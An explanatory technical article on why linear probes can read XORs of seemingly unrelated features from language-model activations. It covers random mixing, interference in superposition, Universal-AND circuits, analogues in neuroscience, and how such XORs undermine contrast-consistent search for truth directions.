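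Fabien Roger tested whether random layers are enough to make XORs decodable. He passed vectors of +1s and −1s through ten randomly initialised ReLU MLPs with skip connections, which add each MLP's input to its output, as a residual stream does. The features were single entries of the input vector. Probes could not decode XORs of these features when the entries were not redundant, but could when he made them very redundant by building each input from many copies of a shorter vector.

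Suppose an input of 1,000 entries consists of 100 copies of each of ten features. The weights on the copies of a feature add up, so each unit behaves as if it had ten inputs. There are only 45 pairwise XORs, compared with 499,500 for 1,000 independent features, while the activation is just as wide. But heavy copying can make the test too easy. Ten features have only 1,024 combinations, so a large training set would contain nearly all of them, and a probe could succeed on the test set by memorising them. A stricter test would leave some combinations out of training.

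Roger thought that features in transformers are often very redundant, though perhaps not redundant enough for this effect. The XOR probe failed on Marks's shuffled network, which suggests that random layers alone are not enough. But training might add the missing redundancy. If many heads and neurons in the trained model carry "Alice", later layers could mix it with "not" even if their own weights were close to random.

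The commenter who objected to the comparison with random weights offered a different explanation, that XORs are decodable because a trained model's activations are so general. General activations benefit the model because they support a wide range of predictions with few further nonlinear steps. The commenter also predicted that XOR probes would do worse before layer 14, where the model has had fewer layers to build general representations.

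Another commenter compared the early layers to reservoir computing, in which a fixed random network computes many functions of its input and researchers train only the final readout. The later layers need different functions for different prompts, so it may be useful to compute many functions early and discard most of them. Marks found this idea interesting. The idea implies that XORs without a use should fade as a model approaches perfect prediction, or if training favours sparse networks. Deleting them should also make the model worse at learning from examples in its prompt.

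Neither commenter reported testing these predictions, and Marks's main results come from layer 14 alone. In Pythia-70m, XOR probes succeeded only at the last layer. This single result is weak evidence that XORs become easier to decode with depth.

A hybrid network would test the role of redundancy more directly. A researcher could keep the trained layers up to some depth, choose a pair of features whose XOR is not yet decodable there, and replace the next few layers with random ones. If random mixing of redundant features makes XORs decodable, this XOR should become decodable after the random layers. If it becomes decodable only with the original layers, the cause must be something those layers learned.

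### Features that interfere with each other

Hoagy proposed that the model computes feature a slightly differently depending on whether feature b is present. If the difference is systematic, a probe can use it to read the XOR of a and b, even though no part of the model is devoted to the XOR. He expected this because a model can fit more computation into the same number of layers if it doesn't keep every feature independent.

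Attention heads can create an interaction between features as a side effect, because a head's attention weights sum to 1. If the word "not" receives some of the attention, less remains for the speaker's name. Suppose a head copies the name to the full stop, writing y₁ = s for plain statements and y₁ = 0.9s for negated ones, where s is +1 for Alice and −1 for Bob. The effect of the name then depends on "not", but the interaction lies along the name's own direction. The XOR is therefore still not separable, as in the earlier example with δ = 0.2u.

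A second head can change this if "not" weakens it by a different amount. Suppose it writes the name along another direction, with y₂ = s for plain statements and y₂ = 0.7s for negated ones. A probe can then compute

9.5y₂ − 8.5y₁,

which equals s for plain statements and −s for negated ones. The score is positive for Alice's plain statements and Bob's negated ones, exactly where has_alice⊕has_not is true.

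The large weights make this probe sensitive to noise. If y₁ and y₂ vary independently around these values, the standard deviation of each must be below about 0.034 for the XOR probe to be 99% accurate. At that noise level, a probe for the name would make practically no errors. Noise partly averages out across heads, so with sixteen heads of each kind, a standard deviation of up to about 0.13 would be acceptable. In Hoagy's proposal, each feature likewise relies on many heads, some of which both features share.

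He expected something similar in MLPs, where neurons that respond to both features would be closer to saturation when b is active, but he did not have an exact picture of how this would work. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, supply a possible ingredient. They trained a small network to compress 100 features, each active 2% of the time, into 20 dimensions and then recover them:

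x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here b is a list of constants, not a feature. Ideally, WᵀW would connect each feature only to itself, but 100 directions in 20 dimensions must overlap, so it also connects unrelated features. Olah and colleagues call these connections interference weights. They do not help the network and may make it less accurate. When the researchers trained a second network from a different random start, only the useful weights agreed between the two networks.

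An interference weight only adds a fixed amount to a sum, so on its own it creates no interaction. The ReLU can turn it into one. Suppose a and b are 1 when true and 0 when false, and the unit meant to recover a computes

z = ReLU(a + 0.1b − 0.2).

The unit's output z is 0.8 when only a is true, 0.9 when both are true and 0 otherwise. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, the same size as the unwanted weight, because b affects the output only when a has switched the unit on. If the residual stream also keeps a and b along separate directions, the score 17a + b − 20z equals their XOR.

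Olah and colleagues describe their results as very preliminary, and they did not look for XORs. But in their networks, superposition connects features in ways that don't benefit the network. In the simplest network, these connections also depend on the random initialization, which suggests a test. If interference produces the XORs, the size of δ for a given pair of features should vary considerably between language models that differ only in their random initialization.

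That test may not be decisive, because interference in language models may be less random than in toy networks. Gong, Lai and colleagues report in *Signal in the Noise* that polysemantic features, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, transfer across model architectures and training methods. They conclude that superposition in language models is not random. So a δ that was stable across models would not rule out interference, although one that varied would be hard to explain if each model computed the XOR because it was useful.

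### What rescaling alone can do

Features can interact even if they share no attention heads or neurons. LLaMA-2 rescales the activation to a roughly fixed length before each attention module or MLP, so adding one feature shrinks the contribution of every other feature. In the example below, the first coordinate stands for the rest of the activation, the second for a and the third for b. The score applies the weights (1, 0.366, 0.366) to the rescaled points.

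| a | b | Before rescaling | Scaled to length 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| true | false | (1, 1, 0) | (0.707, 0.707, 0) | 0.966 |
| false | true | (1, 0, 1) | (0.707, 0, 0.707) | 0.966 |
| true | true | (1, 1, 1) | (0.577, 0.577, 0.577) | 1 |

Before rescaling, the four points form a square, and no linear probe can separate the XOR. After rescaling, they lie on a sphere and no longer share a plane, so a linear probe with a threshold of 0.983 separates the XOR perfectly. But the best probe for the XOR has a gap of only about 0.03 between the classes, compared with about 0.60 for the best probe for feature a.

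The gap for the XOR shrinks quickly when a and b make up less of the activation. If the first coordinate is 10 instead of 1, the gap for a falls to about 0.1 and the gap for the XOR falls to about 0.00001. A single rescaling is therefore a very weak source of XORs unless the two features account for much of the activation's length. Other nonlinear steps would have to produce most of what Marks found.

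### Useful features that overlap with "a and b"

The explanation that Marks favoured starts from features that the model has good reason to compute. Suppose a is "first name is Michael" and b is "last name is Jordan". A model will benefit from recognising Michael Jordan, so it may compute

f = ReLU((v_a + v_b)·h + c₁),

where h is the activation and c₁ is a constant chosen so that f is positive only when both names are present. If the model stores f along a new direction v_f, a probe can read the XOR as

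σ((v_a + v_b − αv_f)·h + c₂), with α > 1.

The function σ turns the score into a probability, and c₂ sets the threshold. If a, b and f are each stored as 0 or 1, the score without c₂ is 0 for neither a nor b, 1 for either one alone, and 2 − α for both. With α = 2, the score for both is 0, so the scores equal the XOR. If α were 1 or less, the score for both would be at least as high as the score for one alone, and no threshold would give the XOR.

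The ReLU is essential here. Without it and with c₁ = −1, f would be a + b − 1, which a probe could already compute from a and b. With α = 2, the scores would be 2, 1, 1 and 0, so no single threshold would separate the XOR cases from the others.

Functions other than AND also let a probe recover the XOR. Of the 16 Boolean functions of two features, ten contain an interaction, and the other six depend on at most one feature. If the model stores any of the ten along its own direction, a probe can combine it with a and b to get the XOR. One commenter concluded that the XOR requires no extra computation once the model computes any such function. Marks replied that this does not resolve the puzzle, since it is unclear why a model would compute any of them for two arbitrary features.

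He answers that many useful features might each be somewhat correlated with "a and b", beyond their correlation with a and b separately, and a probe could add up their signals, so no single feature has to match "a and b". For example, a feature such as "a woman is denying something" could be useful for reading stories and would tend to be active when has_alice and has_not are both true.

Even has_true⊕has_banana may result from such a feature. Marks used this pair as his clearest example of a useless XOR, but "false banana" is a common name for enset, a plant grown for food in Ethiopia. If LLaMA-2-13B has a feature for that phrase, with value g, then the XOR is a − b + 2g, where a is has_true and b is has_banana. Nobody has reported whether the model has this feature, but the example shows how hard it is to choose two words whose combination has no meaning.

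The number of weakly related features a probe would need depends on how strong the XOR signal is in each one. Suppose that after removing what a and b separately predict, each useful feature carries an XOR signal of 0.1 against independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe using one such feature would be right 54% of the time, and it would need about 540 to reach 99%. If the signal in each feature were as large as its noise, six would be enough. These figures assume that the probe has found the best weights, which is harder with Marks's roughly 2,400 training examples when the signal is spread over hundreds of features. If the features share much of their noise, adding more helps less.

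Marks doubted his explanation for a similar reason. Near-perfect accuracy requires either many features with the right correlations or a few with very little noise, and he found both surprising for features as random as the ones he chose. He still gave this explanation more weight than any other. Unlike the idea that XORs appear by chance in any large network, it relies on useful computation that exists only in a trained model, so the failure of the shuffled network does not count against it.

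### Tests and what is known of their results

Hoagy suggested several ways to test interference. The table gives a result that would count against it in each case.

| Test | Result against interference | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small model on separate features with no reason to compute their XORs | XOR probes stay at the baseline even when the model must pack many features together | Roger's networks were small but untrained, and the toy network in *Compressed Computation* learned to compute ANDs |
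| Build weights by hand that compute features in superposition | XORs are not decodable | No published test of this explanation found |
| Remove the heads and neurons that matter for a, then probe for the XOR | The XOR stays just as decodable | No published result found |
| Measure how far activations lie from the XOR probe's threshold | The margin is about as wide as for a or b | Marks's principal components suggest a small margin but do not measure it |

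Hand-built weights would give the clearest answer, since the researcher would know that no part of the network was built to compute XORs. Hoagy had less confidence in removing heads and neurons, which could destroy a dedicated XOR computation or leave enough of feature a behind for interference to continue. He also noted that a narrow margin would prove little, because an XOR from a dedicated computation might have low salience too. Olah and colleagues mention unpublished work from early 2024 on interference weights in a more realistic setting by Hoagy Cunningham, who is apparently the same person. They do not say that it examined XORs.

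Repeating Marks's experiment with invented names for the speakers and an invented word in place of "not" could help to separate interference from his own explanation. A researcher would first need to check that probes can still decode each of them. A model is unlikely to have useful features for combinations of meaningless words, so the XOR should become much harder to decode if it depends on such features. If it comes from shared heads and neurons or from random mixing, it should remain decodable as long as the new words draw similar attention and are as redundant in the activations as the old ones. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

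## XORs that come from computing with Boolean features

Random mixing and interference would make the XOR an accident. Shah's original suggestion gave it a purpose: once a model has separate directions for a, b and a⊕b, later layers can read any Boolean function of a and b linearly. To see why, let a and b be +1 when true and −1 when false. Every Boolean function of the two then has the form

c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab

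for some choice of the four numbers. AND, for example, is (1 + a + b + ab)/4, which is 1 when both features are true and 0 otherwise. The product ab is the XOR apart from its sign, so the three directions and a constant are all the formula needs.

How much a model gains from the XOR direction depends on which component reads it. A neuron applies a threshold, so it can already compute 14 of the 16 Boolean functions of a and b from those two features alone, and the XOR direction adds only XOR and its negation. An attention head copies weighted sums of the (rescaled) activation's entries from one position to another, without applying a threshold to them. From a and b alone, only the six functions that depend on at most one feature are exact weighted sums. With the XOR direction, a head can copy any of the 16.

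A direction for "a and b" would work equally well, because ab = 4(a AND b) − 1 − a − b. Shah's argument is therefore a reason for a model to store some interaction between two features, but not necessarily their XOR. If the features are rare, AND is more efficient because it is almost always zero.

### Computing combinations before they are needed

has_true⊕has_banana seems to have no use, so usefulness can explain it only if the model learned a general procedure that combines features whether or not a later layer uses the result.

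Gwern, the commenter who compared the early layers to a reservoir, gave a reason why training might produce such a procedure. A transformer has no recurrent state that summarises the task so far, so its early layers have little information about what the later layers will need. Gwern thought that computing many combinations early and discarding most of them fitted the finding that researchers can prune much of a trained network without harm. The pruning evidence is indirect, because it doesn't show what the removed parts computed. Another commenter pointed out that attention gives even the first layers access to every earlier token, although those tokens have been processed little by then.

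Marks sketched a more specific version, in which the MLPs in layers 0 to 5 might compute the XORs of all available features indiscriminately, while later layers compute a new feature only when there is a reason to. He called this wacky but plausible. It would explain XORs of features that depend on single words, such as has_alice⊕has_not, but not necessarily has_alice⊕label, since the model first has to compute whether the statement is true. That may happen early enough for this version to explain has_alice⊕label too, because Poulis and colleagues could already decode the truth of plain city statements at layer 4 in a newer Llama model.

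Researchers could test this idea using features that become decodable at different depths. If Marks's sketch is right, XORs of two early features should appear in the first few layers, and XORs involving a feature that first appears in, say, layer 15 should usually stay undecodable.

### Many ANDs from few neurons

With a and b now equal to 1 when true and 0 when false, the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) computes their AND. A general procedure that gave each pair its own neuron would need 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed that a layer can compute these ANDs with far fewer neurons if only a few features are true at once.

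They call the task Universal AND. The input has m Boolean features, at most s of them true at a time, and a single layer has to make the AND of every pair linearly readable. Their standard for "readable" is stricter than linear separability. For each pair, some weighted sum of the neurons' outputs must be within ε of 1 when both features are true and within ε of 0 otherwise. They chose it because a feature that is only linearly separable can have an arbitrarily small margin, and then even a further MLP may be unable to combine it with another feature.

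In their construction, each neuron reads a small random subset of the features, counts how many are true, and subtracts 1. The ReLU then turns negative results into zero. To read "a and b", one averages the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each feature with a probability of 5%. A typical pair then shares 25 neurons. If three features are true in total, the average output of those 25 neurons will be about

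- 1.05 if a and b are both true,
- 0.10 if only one of them is true,
- 0.01 if neither is true.

A threshold of 0.5 separates the first case from the others, so 10,000 neurons can compute what would otherwise take 499,500. Each neuron takes part in more than a thousand ANDs. Errors come from other true features in the same subsets, and averaging keeps them small.

The proof requires a number of neurons proportional to (log m)⁸/ε², which eventually grows much more slowly than the number of pairs. With the unspecified constant set to 1 and ε = 0.25, however, the formula gives fewer neurons than pairs only above about 100,000 features. The example above uses fewer neurons than pairs with 1,000 features, so the proof's bound is far from tight.

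If the input features are in superposition, the requirement rises to roughly √m neurons in the theorem, or m^(2/3) in the paper's abstract. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves lower bounds for a stricter problem, in which the inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. It also finds an exponential gap between the number of neurons needed to compute with features and the number needed merely to store them. A language model is therefore likely to run short of neurons for computing with features long before it runs short of directions for storing them, which would push it to share neurons between computations.

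Once the pairwise ANDs are readable, so are the pairwise XORs, as shown earlier. Larger XORs are harder. Hänni and colleagues extend their construction to ANDs of three or more features, and the XOR of a, b and c is

a + b + c − 2(ab + ac + bc) + 4abc.

If each term is off by up to ε, the three-way XOR can be off by up to 13ε, compared with 4ε for two features. For n features, the maximum error is (3ⁿ − 1)/2 times ε. With ε = 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 is guaranteed to work for pairs but not for groups of three. This is a possible mechanism for Shah's decay postulate, because if a model computed ANDs with a fixed error, its XORs would become less reliable as they included more features.

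### Random weights and the shuffled network

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a layer with random weights solves the Universal-AND problem if it is wide enough. The readout compares neurons whose weights on a and b have the same sign with neurons whose weights on them have opposite signs. Suppose the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and no other feature is true. If both a and b are true, the neurons with matching signs output 0.80 on average and the others 0.33. If only a is true, both groups average 0.40, and if neither is true, both output zero. So the two averages differ only when both features are true.

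They suggest that this could explain Marks's findings, because a probe could detect combinations that the network never uses. But the XOR probe's failure on the shuffled copy of LLaMA-2-13B is evidence against an explanation based on random weights alone.

The two results can both be true, because the theorem guarantees that a suitable readout exists, while Marks's probe had to learn one from limited data. The theorem also assumes that all but a few features contribute nothing to the neurons. XORs of non-redundant features were not decodable in Roger's random networks, but those networks did not meet this condition, since every entry of his inputs was +1 or −1. Training may make a language model's features sparse enough for the construction to work.

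Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant share of the features in real networks are sparse, as their theory assumes. They also note that the theory covers only features with two values.

### The circuit that training finds

Training may not find a construction even if one exists. In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas tested whether it does for the Universal-AND problem. His main network had 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and a separate linear readout for each pair of inputs. Using one neuron per pair would have required 4,950 neurons. Exactly three inputs were active in each example, so most pairs had no active input. He therefore weighted the errors to make pairs with zero, one and two active inputs count equally, and he also used weight decay.

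The network learned the task, but with a different circuit from the one in the proof. Most weights in the proof's circuit are zero, whereas every neuron in the trained network gave every input one of two nonzero weights. Representative values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which weight. Only the signs and the ratio matter, because the readout can rescale everything.

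So for any two inputs a and b, the neurons fall into four classes. The table gives each class's output when no other input is active, with a constant of 0.05 added before the ReLU.

| Class | Weight on a | Weight on b | Share of neurons | Neither | Only a | Only b | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
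| B2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper gives class C the same share as B1 and B2, but the shares would then add up to more than 100%.)

Class A outputs 0.05 + 0.1a + 0.1b in all four cases, so it contains no interaction. The interaction comes from the other 44% of neurons, which have a negative weight that can switch them off. If A, B1, B2 and C stand for the average outputs of the classes, the readouts are

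a AND b = 4A − 4B1 − 4B2 + 4C

a⊕b = (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C

a = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C.

Putting the values from the table into these sums confirms all three. In the paper, the coefficients of B1 and B2 in the last sum are swapped, so the printed version is 1 for "only b" and 0 for "only a", and so decodes b instead. The mistake does not affect Newgas's argument, because the sizes of the weights are the same.

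Newgas trained the network only on ANDs, but the XOR is still available because the four classes respond differently enough for some weighted sum to reproduce any function of a and b. The same method works for all functions of three features, with eight classes, though he notes that the error grows quickly with the number of inputs.

Newgas gives two reasons why training produced the dense circuit instead of the sparse one. A dense circuit has more neurons to average out the noise from other inputs, and weight decay favours many small weights over a few large ones. By his approximate calculation, the variance of the error is proportional to s²/d for the dense circuit, where d is the number of neurons, and to s/(√d log²m) for the sparse one, so the dense circuit has lower variance if s grows slowly enough. This comparison applies to very large networks. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the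 sparse construction would not be very sparse, because its formula would connect each neuron to about 67% of the inputs.

### Why a probe can still generalise

The XOR readout needs larger weights, which most penalties discourage. It is also noisier, because its largest weight falls on class C, the smallest class. If every neuron has the same amount of independent noise, the sum for the XOR is about 3.5 times as noisy as the sum for *a*.

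However, a probe trained only on examples where b is false can mix the two readouts, so comparing them does not settle Marks's question. We can calculate such a probe's scores from the table of neuron classes. Suppose the penalty on large weights is strong, so that each neuron's weight is proportional to the difference a makes to its output in training. On a scale where training examples score 0 when a is false and 1 when a is true, the scores are as follows.

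| | a false | a true |
|---|---|---|
| b false, as in training | 0 | 1 |
| b true | 0.48 | 1.35 |

When b is true, a still raises the score by 0.87, so the interaction weakens the probe's signal by only about 13%. But b raises the score by 0.48 on its own, so examples with only b score just below the threshold of 0.5. With any noise, the probe would get many of these wrong, although it would still rank examples with a above examples without it. The main problem for this probe is therefore an ordinary overlap between the directions for a and b, and choosing a new threshold could fix most of the errors it causes.

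On balanced data, the same table gives each input about eight times as much variance as the XOR. This agrees with Marks's observation that has_alice and has_not were more salient than their XOR. The difference arises here even though nothing records which features are basic.

### From related features to unrelated ones

Newgas's network had to compute the AND of every pair of features, so each pair was useful. To explain has_true⊕has_banana, the argument must also cover features that no computation combines, and Newgas proposes that it does. Suppose a model has to compute ANDs within one group of features and separately within another. Noise averages out best if both tasks use all the neurons, so training may produce one large circuit for both. A linear probe could then also read the XOR of a feature from one group with a feature from the other, even though no part of the model reads it.

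His network does not test this, but the experiment would be simple. A researcher could divide the 100 inputs into two groups of 50, train a network only on pairs within each group, and then probe for XORs across the groups.

Two existing results give some reason to expect success. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the pattern of readout weights was similar and the loss was worse only by a constant factor. Random weights treat every pair of features alike, whether or not the task combines them. In a forum discussion of the Universal-AND problem, a member of Hänni's team reported that, with 100 neurons, the errors with a frozen random layer were about as small as those after full training, for both ANDs and XORs. The team considered this weak evidence because they had no clear standard for how small the errors should be.

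The readouts work on the outputs of the neurons, while Marks probed the residual stream of a language model. An MLP usually has more neurons than the residual stream has entries, and a second set of weights compresses the neurons' outputs before adding them to the stream. Unneeded XORs could be lost if training shaped those weights to pass on only the useful combinations, but they would survive if the weights preserve most of the differences between neurons. A researcher could check this by training XOR probes on the neurons' outputs and on the residual stream of the same layer, and comparing the accuracies.

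This explanation also predicts that XORs become harder to decode when more features are active. In the toy network, solutions of a different kind began to appear once ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, especially when there were no more neurons than inputs. In one of them, each output was 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, with no interaction between them. Short statements about cities presumably activate fewer features than Amazon reviews do, so the prediction fits the failure to decode an XOR from the reviews. This is only weak support, because the review experiment also used a different model and a feature that was itself harder to decode. Adding irrelevant clauses to Marks's city statements would be a cleaner test.

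Newgas expects the two-valued weights to occur only in toy models and does not consider them essential. He knew of indirect evidence that language models contain such circuits, but he knew of no solid example.

### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists have studied the same geometry in animals. A neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity if its response to one aspect of a task depends on another aspect. This dependence is an interaction in the sense used here.

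A memory task with picture pairs illustrates why this is useful. Suppose a monkey has learned that picture A goes with A′ and B with B′. A readout neuron should respond to the sequences A–A′ and B–B′ but not to A–B′ or B–A′. This is the negation of an XOR, so a linear readout can't compute it if every input neuron responds to only one of the pictures. Adding one neuron that distinguishes A′ from B′ only after A makes it possible.

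Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from monkeys performing a memory task. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, they reported that single neurons in the prefrontal cortex are tuned to mixtures of several aspects of the task. According to the summary in *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, activity has more dimensions when neurons respond to nonlinear mixtures than when they respond to single conditions or linear mixtures. The number of classifications a linear readout can make grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With eight conditions, seven dimensions are enough to make all 256 possible groupings separable. Most of these groupings correspond to nothing in the task, and they would include XORs without a meaning.

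Random connections, like those in a reservoir network, are an obvious source of such mixtures. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a simulated reservoir of 1,000 units, 99.9% of which had a statistically significant interaction between the choice made and the phase of the task. This supports Gwern's comparison, although a significant interaction in single units can still be too small for accurate decoding.

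In *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) examined recordings from monkeys that saw two images in turn and responded from memory after a one-second delay. Fixed random connections only partly explained the mixed selectivity in the recordings. The model matched the pattern after rewiring inspired by Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons that are active together become stronger. Marks's comparison with the shuffled network also suggests that random connections are only part of the explanation. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in the dorsolateral prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex, though it was more prominent in the prefrontal area. It is therefore unclear how widespread these interactions are, even in the brain.

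### The cost to generalisation

Interactions make more groupings decodable but can also make a readout less general. Neuroscientists measure this with the cross-condition test described earlier, which comes from Bernardi, Benna and colleagues' (2019) work on the geometry of abstraction in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains that the result depends on the angles between coding directions. The classifier transfers fully if the direction from circles to triangles is the same for both colours, and performs at chance if the two directions are at right angles.

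In the worked model of a probe, the cosine of this angle is

(α² − γ²)/(α² + γ²).

It is 1 when there is no interaction and 0 when the XOR is as salient as the feature, the case Marks described. Between these values, a network can have a decodable XOR and still generalise well, as the worked model showed.

*Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* gives an experimental example of the drawback. During high-frequency stimulation, cortical activity before a movement had more dimensions, and a linear readout generalised less well. The paper illustrates this with points on a ring. A classifier trained to separate top from bottom on the left half of a flat ring also works on the right half, but it may fail if the ring bends out of its plane.

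Learning can also improve generalisation. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* tracked how neurons coded context, shape and an XOR over four stages of learning. One set of stimuli signalled the context with blue or green, and another with pink or khaki. At first, neurons' selectivity for context in one set was not significantly correlated with their selectivity in the other (r = −0.15). By the last stage the two were positively correlated (r = 0.37), and a classifier for context trained on one set worked on the other.

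The XORs in these experiments matter for the task, unlike has_true⊕has_banana, so the results are better evidence that interactions can be useful than that networks compute arbitrary ones. But the method would transfer to language models. Researchers could track a pair of features across Pythia's training checkpoints and measure how well a probe decodes their XOR and how well a probe for one feature generalises when the other changes. If early training produces general-purpose combinations that later training suppresses, XOR accuracy should first rise and then fall, while generalisation improves.

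## XORs that carry meaning

Some XORs are useful for a model to represent. Whether they look like XORs depends on which features we take as basic. In each row below, every feature is the XOR of the other two, or the negation of that XOR.

| Setting | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | the right answer is "Yes" | the text ends in "Yes" | the text gives the right answer |
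| Statements of fact | the statement is true | the statement contains "not" | the fact it mentions holds |
| The board game Othello | a disc is black | black moves next | the disc belongs to the player who moves next |

### Finding truth with contrast pairs

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method by Collin Burns and colleagues that started the exchange between Marks and Shah, depends on an XOR. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind critique CCS in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023).

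The method turns each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into a text x⁺ that ends in "Yes" and a text x⁻ that ends in "No". After subtracting each group's average activation, as described earlier, the researcher also divides each entry by its standard deviation within the group. A linear probe, followed by a function that squeezes its output between 0 and 1, gives each text a score p, meant as the probability that the answer is right. Training minimises the following loss, summed over all pairs:

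[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is right. Two probabilities of 0.5 also add up to 1, but the second term would then add 0.25 to the loss, so training pushes one of them towards zero. The method answers "Yes" to a question if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5. The loss doesn't distinguish true from false, so the researcher has to decide afterwards whether a high probability means true or false.

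The right answer to "Are cats mammals?" is "Yes", and the right answer to "Are cats birds?" is "No". Whether a text gives the right answer is the XOR of "the right answer is Yes" and "the text ends in No". If a model stored these two features only as separate additive signals, no linear probe could find their XOR, and CCS would fail. CCS sometimes succeeds, which is evidence that models linearly represent at least this XOR, one that is obviously useful to them.

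### Any feature of the question will do

The loss does not single out the right answer, as Farquhar and colleagues prove. Let h be any feature of the question, equal to 1 or 0, such as whether it contains the letter z. Suppose a probe gives the scores p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0,

and the second is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. The average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is h, so the method would report the presence of a z as its answer. This probe computes the XOR of h and "the text ends in No".

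Their second theorem starts from any probe and any feature g. Wherever the probe's answer to a question differs from g, the proof replaces each of its two scores, p, with 1 − p. The loss stays the same, and the answers now match g everywhere. The proof needs a symmetric version of the loss because the original's second term rewards only scores near 0. A probe that gave every text the same score would minimize the original loss at 0.4 and the symmetric loss at either 0.4 or 0.6.

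Neither theorem guarantees that a linear probe can produce the required scores. A probe can produce them on a small training set by overfitting, but on new questions it can do so only if the activations contain an interaction between h and the attached answer. RAX implies that they contain this interaction for every linearly decodable h. If its strongest version were true, CCS would have an almost perfect solution for each such feature of the question, and the loss would not distinguish the right one from the others.

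### Why normalisation leaves the XOR

Let y be +1 for "Yes" texts and −1 for "No" texts, let f be +1 if the right answer is "Yes" and −1 otherwise, and let h be +1 or −1 for some unrelated feature of the question. The average activation for each combination then contains the terms

m + yA + fB₁ + hB₂ + yfC₁ + yhC₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are interactions with the attached answer. (An interaction between f and h would not affect the argument.) As in Marks's test with the city statements, subtracting the averages of the "Yes" and "No" texts removes m and yA but leaves both interactions, provided that f and h are balanced and independent.

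The researcher has to remove yA, because a probe that detects "Yes" also has zero loss. This probe corresponds to a feature h that is the same for every question, and it gives every question the same answer.

In CCS, what matters is the difference between the two texts of a pair. The average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻), which depends only on the difference between the two activations. Leaving aside the division by standard deviations, that difference is

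2fC₁ + 2hC₂.

The separate effects of f and h cancel, so only interactions remain. C₁ leads to the right answer and C₂ to the unrelated feature. Both belong to XORs with the attached answer, so Shah noted that more normalisation might break the intended use of CCS as well. A researcher who knew about h could remove C₂ and keep C₁ by subtracting a separate average for each combination of y and h. But CCS was meant for cases where nobody knows which features might interfere.

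This also helps explain why CCS and simpler methods give similar results. One simpler method applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences and uses the sign of the first component. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's estimate that this method is about 97–98% as effective as CCS. If C₁ and C₂ are at right angles and C₂ is twice as long, C₂ accounts for four times as much variance in the differences, so the first component will follow the unrelated feature.

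### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice with film reviews and Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. They made a pair of texts from each review, one ending by calling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative". For half of the pairs, they added "Banana" to both texts, and for the rest they added "Shed". They took activations at the last token in layer 30 of 80 and ran each method from 50 random starting points.

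With the original texts, CCS, PCA and k-means clustering all identified the reviews' sentiment with high accuracy. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means predicted the added word with high accuracy instead. The CCS probes split into two groups, and many of them predicted the word with 100% accuracy.

The methods received no labels, so they could not have overfitted to the words. Chinchilla must therefore represent an interaction between "banana" and "positive", even though combining them has no evident use. In these texts, that interaction was more salient than the one that indicates the right answer. Earlier evidence suggested that arbitrary XORs are less salient than the features they combine, but they can still be more salient than useful XORs.

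A linear probe might read this XOR less accurately from a single text than the 100% figure suggests. The two texts of a pair contain the same review, so much of the variation between reviews cancels in their difference. A probe given only one text has to detect the interaction despite that variation.

The outcome also varied between datasets and models. When the task was to choose the topic of a text, the right choice was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the added word. PCA and k-means usually found the right choice, while CCS sometimes found the right choice and sometimes the added word. The added words had less effect on FLAN-T5-XXL, a Google model trained to follow instructions. A supervised probe did well on most tasks, but this is weak evidence that the right answer was still linearly decodable, because Farquhar and colleagues report the probe's accuracy on its training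 data.

In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random before the final answer. The unsupervised methods now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. FLAN-T5-XXL also showed this pattern, but only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. The relevant XOR is true when Alice's opinion and the final answer are different words. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected whether the word was repeated, rather than a representation of Alice's beliefs. Detecting repeated words is useful for predicting text, so this XOR is less obscure than it seems when described as a combination of two opinions.

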